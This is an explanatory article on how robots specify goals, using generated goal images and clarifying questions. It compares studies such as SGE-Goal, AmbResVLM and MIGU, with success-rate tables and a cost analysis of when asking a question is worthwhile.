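An image generator can draw the goal image from the instruction and a picture of the starting scene, so nobody has to set up the finished scene. In *FoAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a policy receives both the generated image and the original instruction. The instruction helps when the image doesn't show part of the goal, such as which shelf of a closed locker the object should be on.

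The generator has to fill in every visible detail that the words leave open. Given "put the fork to the left of the plate", it must also set the fork's distance and angle. Suppose it draws a straight fork 10 cm from the rim, a distance the user never specified. The picture satisfies the sentence, but a check that compares the result closely with the picture will accept a fork at 10 cm, which is too far, and reject one at the 4 cm the user prefers. Aligning the images on the plate does not help, because the error is in the fork's position relative to the plate.

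Even if the generator draws an acceptable scene, the check has only one example of success. Twenty pictures would show more variation, but it would reflect how the generator tends to draw forks, which may differ from what the user would accept. Showing the user one picture before the robot moves is more informative, because the user can say if the fork is too far away.

*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) presents SGE-Goal, a system that reduces one source of unwanted choices. One model marks the region containing the objects to be moved, a second predicts the region they will occupy afterwards, and a third uses both regions to draw the finished scene. The third model's training penalises changes outside those regions, which discourages it from moving the background or inventing objects.

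The researchers judged the images by how often a robot succeeded when it used them. They kept the policy the same, changed only the generator, and had the robot do up to five simulated tasks in a row:

| Goal given to the policy | First task completed | All five completed |
|---|---|---|
| Real image of the finished scene | 73.6% | Not tested |
| Image from SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Image from Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% |
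| Image from SGE-Goal's base model, before training | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| Instruction only | 59.0% | 0.2% |

On the first task, images from the untrained base model led to less success than the instruction alone, so a poor picture can be worse than none. Without the prediction of where objects end up, success with SGE-Goal fell sharply, to 60.1% on the first task and 3.5% on all five.

The advantage over five tasks depended on the policy. With a second policy, SGE-Goal was still the best generator on the first task, at 29.2%, but the robot never completed all five tasks with any generator. On another simulated benchmark, the robot succeeded in 12 of 96 trials with Gemini 3 Pro Image and 10 with the better version of SGE-Goal, a difference too small to show which generator is better.

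Chatterjee and colleagues also scored the images. Generators that more often showed the right object in the right final state led to more successes, with rank correlations of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings). How realistic the images looked was almost unrelated to success, so realism is a poor basis for choosing a generator.

The simulator's test decided whether each task was done, so an arbitrary detail in the picture did no harm as long as the robot's result passed. A check that compared the result with the picture could reject an acceptable result because of such a detail. A check that adopted SGE-Goal's rule of leaving everything else unchanged would also be wrong for the fork, because States 1 and 4 differ from the starting scene in ways the user accepts.

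### Asking what the instruction meant

A robot can ask the user about details a command leaves open instead of guessing. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to be overconfident in their interpretations of vague commands and often produce results very different from what the user wanted. Asking targeted questions made the results more consistent and closer to the user's intention.

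Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, trained a model called AmbResVLM to detect ambiguous instructions. It compares the instruction with a picture of the scene to determine whether the words identify the objects. If they don't, it writes a question, interprets the answer and marks the chosen objects in the image. A policy trained on five demonstrations per task then uses the marked locations.

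The researchers used a real arm to test three tasks, such as placing a cup on a tray, in four conditions with 20 trials each. Average success was 97.1% with AmbResVLM and 69.6% with the best alternative, which looked for objects that resembled those in the demonstrations. About four fifths of the gain came from one condition in which, for example, the demonstrations used a blue cup but the user now wanted the yellow one beside it. In that condition, the alternative succeeded in 0%, 0% and 30% of trials on the three tasks, compared with 95%, 100% and 95% for AmbResVLM.

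The alternative could not learn which cup the user wanted, even from a clear instruction. The comparison therefore shows the value of specifying an object but doesn't isolate the value of asking. A robot that was told "the yellow cup" at the start might have done as well as one that asked.

AmbResVLM was also poor at deciding when to ask. On real scenes, it flagged 78% of the ambiguous instructions, but only 48% of the instructions it flagged were ambiguous. If half the test instructions were ambiguous, as in the full dataset, it must have flagged about 85% of the clear ones. In simulation, it flagged 97% of the ambiguous instructions and about 90% of the clear ones, which is close to asking every time.

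### When a question is worth its cost

Whether so many questions are a problem depends on how much they cost compared with mistakes. *CATWAY* (2026) gives a language model explicit costs. Acting on an ambiguous instruction costs 5 and acting on a clear one costs nothing. Asking costs 1 if the instruction was clear and nothing if it was ambiguous. If p is the probability that the instruction is ambiguous, and we set aside impossible or unsafe requests, then

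expected cost of acting = 5p

expected cost of asking = 1 − p.

Asking is cheaper when p is above 1/6, or about 17%. The table applies these costs to AmbResVLM's error rates on real scenes:

| Share of instructions that are ambiguous | Always ask | Never ask | Ask when AmbResVLM flags ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

In either case, a robot would do better with a fixed rule than with AmbResVLM's judgment, although the right rule depends on how often its users are unclear.

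*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) gives the robot a penalty for interrupting with a question. The penalty is high just after the robot has asked something and falls as time passes. The robot asks only if its uncertainty about the goal outweighs the current penalty.

*MIGU* (2026) makes the robot's decision to ask a question depend on what the answer would change. The robot assigns a probability to each interpretation of the instruction and keeps just enough of the most likely ones to total at least 90%. It then compares the value of acting on the best interpretation with the value of asking a yes-or-no question first. If there are two forks on the table and the user is equally likely to mean either, acting at once succeeds half the time. A question that identifies the fork is then worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than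 half the value of success. If one fork has a probability of 95%, the robot ignores the other and doesn't ask.

This calculation goes wrong if it treats interpretations as mutually exclusive when the user would accept any of them. If a user asks for "any marker" and ten are on the table, the robot may give each marker a 10% probability of being the intended one. Picking one without asking then appears to have a 10% chance of success, although it is certain to satisfy the user. The robot needs to include "any of them" as a possible meaning. It needs to ask about a feature only if the user would reject some of the results it might produce.

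### Distinguishing indifference from neglect

In the table example, the robot should ask how far the fork goes from the plate, but not where the mug goes. The sentence about the fork mentions neither, so the robot can't tell from the words alone which one to ask about.

Demonstrations may not show which details matter to the user either. When a detail varied between pictures of success, the user did not mind the variation. With demonstrations, though, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) points out that a person may let something vary by accident. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may carry it at various distances from a laptop even though they want it kept well away.

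The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated behaviour in which the demonstrator either controlled the feature or ignored it. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to an apple, so that the user isn't asked pointless questions. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

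Twelve people tried this with a real arm. When the robot named a neglected feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it asked for more demonstrations without explanation, the reward got worse by 0.018, and when it first showed them its current behaviour, by 0.016. The differences were statistically significant but small. The researchers had told participants to care about all four features and made sure the robot always named the right one. The study shows that naming a neglected feature helps people demonstrate it, but it didn't test whether the robot could tell when someone really doesn't care about a feature.

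### Choosing the question

If the missing information is in the scene, a robot should look for it before asking the user. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) separates incomplete observation from unclear intent and lets the robot gather more visual evidence first. The robot can move its camera to check whether a second fork is hidden behind the mug, but a new view won't show whether the user would accept a fork 10 cm from the plate.

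When several objects could match an instruction, a good question separates them quickly and is easy to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a method that asks about the visual attribute, such as colour or shape, that most reduces the uncertainty. The method also takes into account how easily people can answer, because an uncertain answer leads to another question.

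Identifying the fork still doesn't settle how close to the plate it has to be. The user may never have thought of the limit in centimetres, so instead of asking for a number, the robot could show the fork at different distances and ask whether each is acceptable, much as Singh and colleagues' robot asked about finished scenes. Suppose the user accepts 4 cm and rejects 25 cm. If the robot then always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range, five more answers locate the outer limit to within 1 cm. The inner limit and the angle would take further questions, which are easier to justify if the robot will set the table every day.
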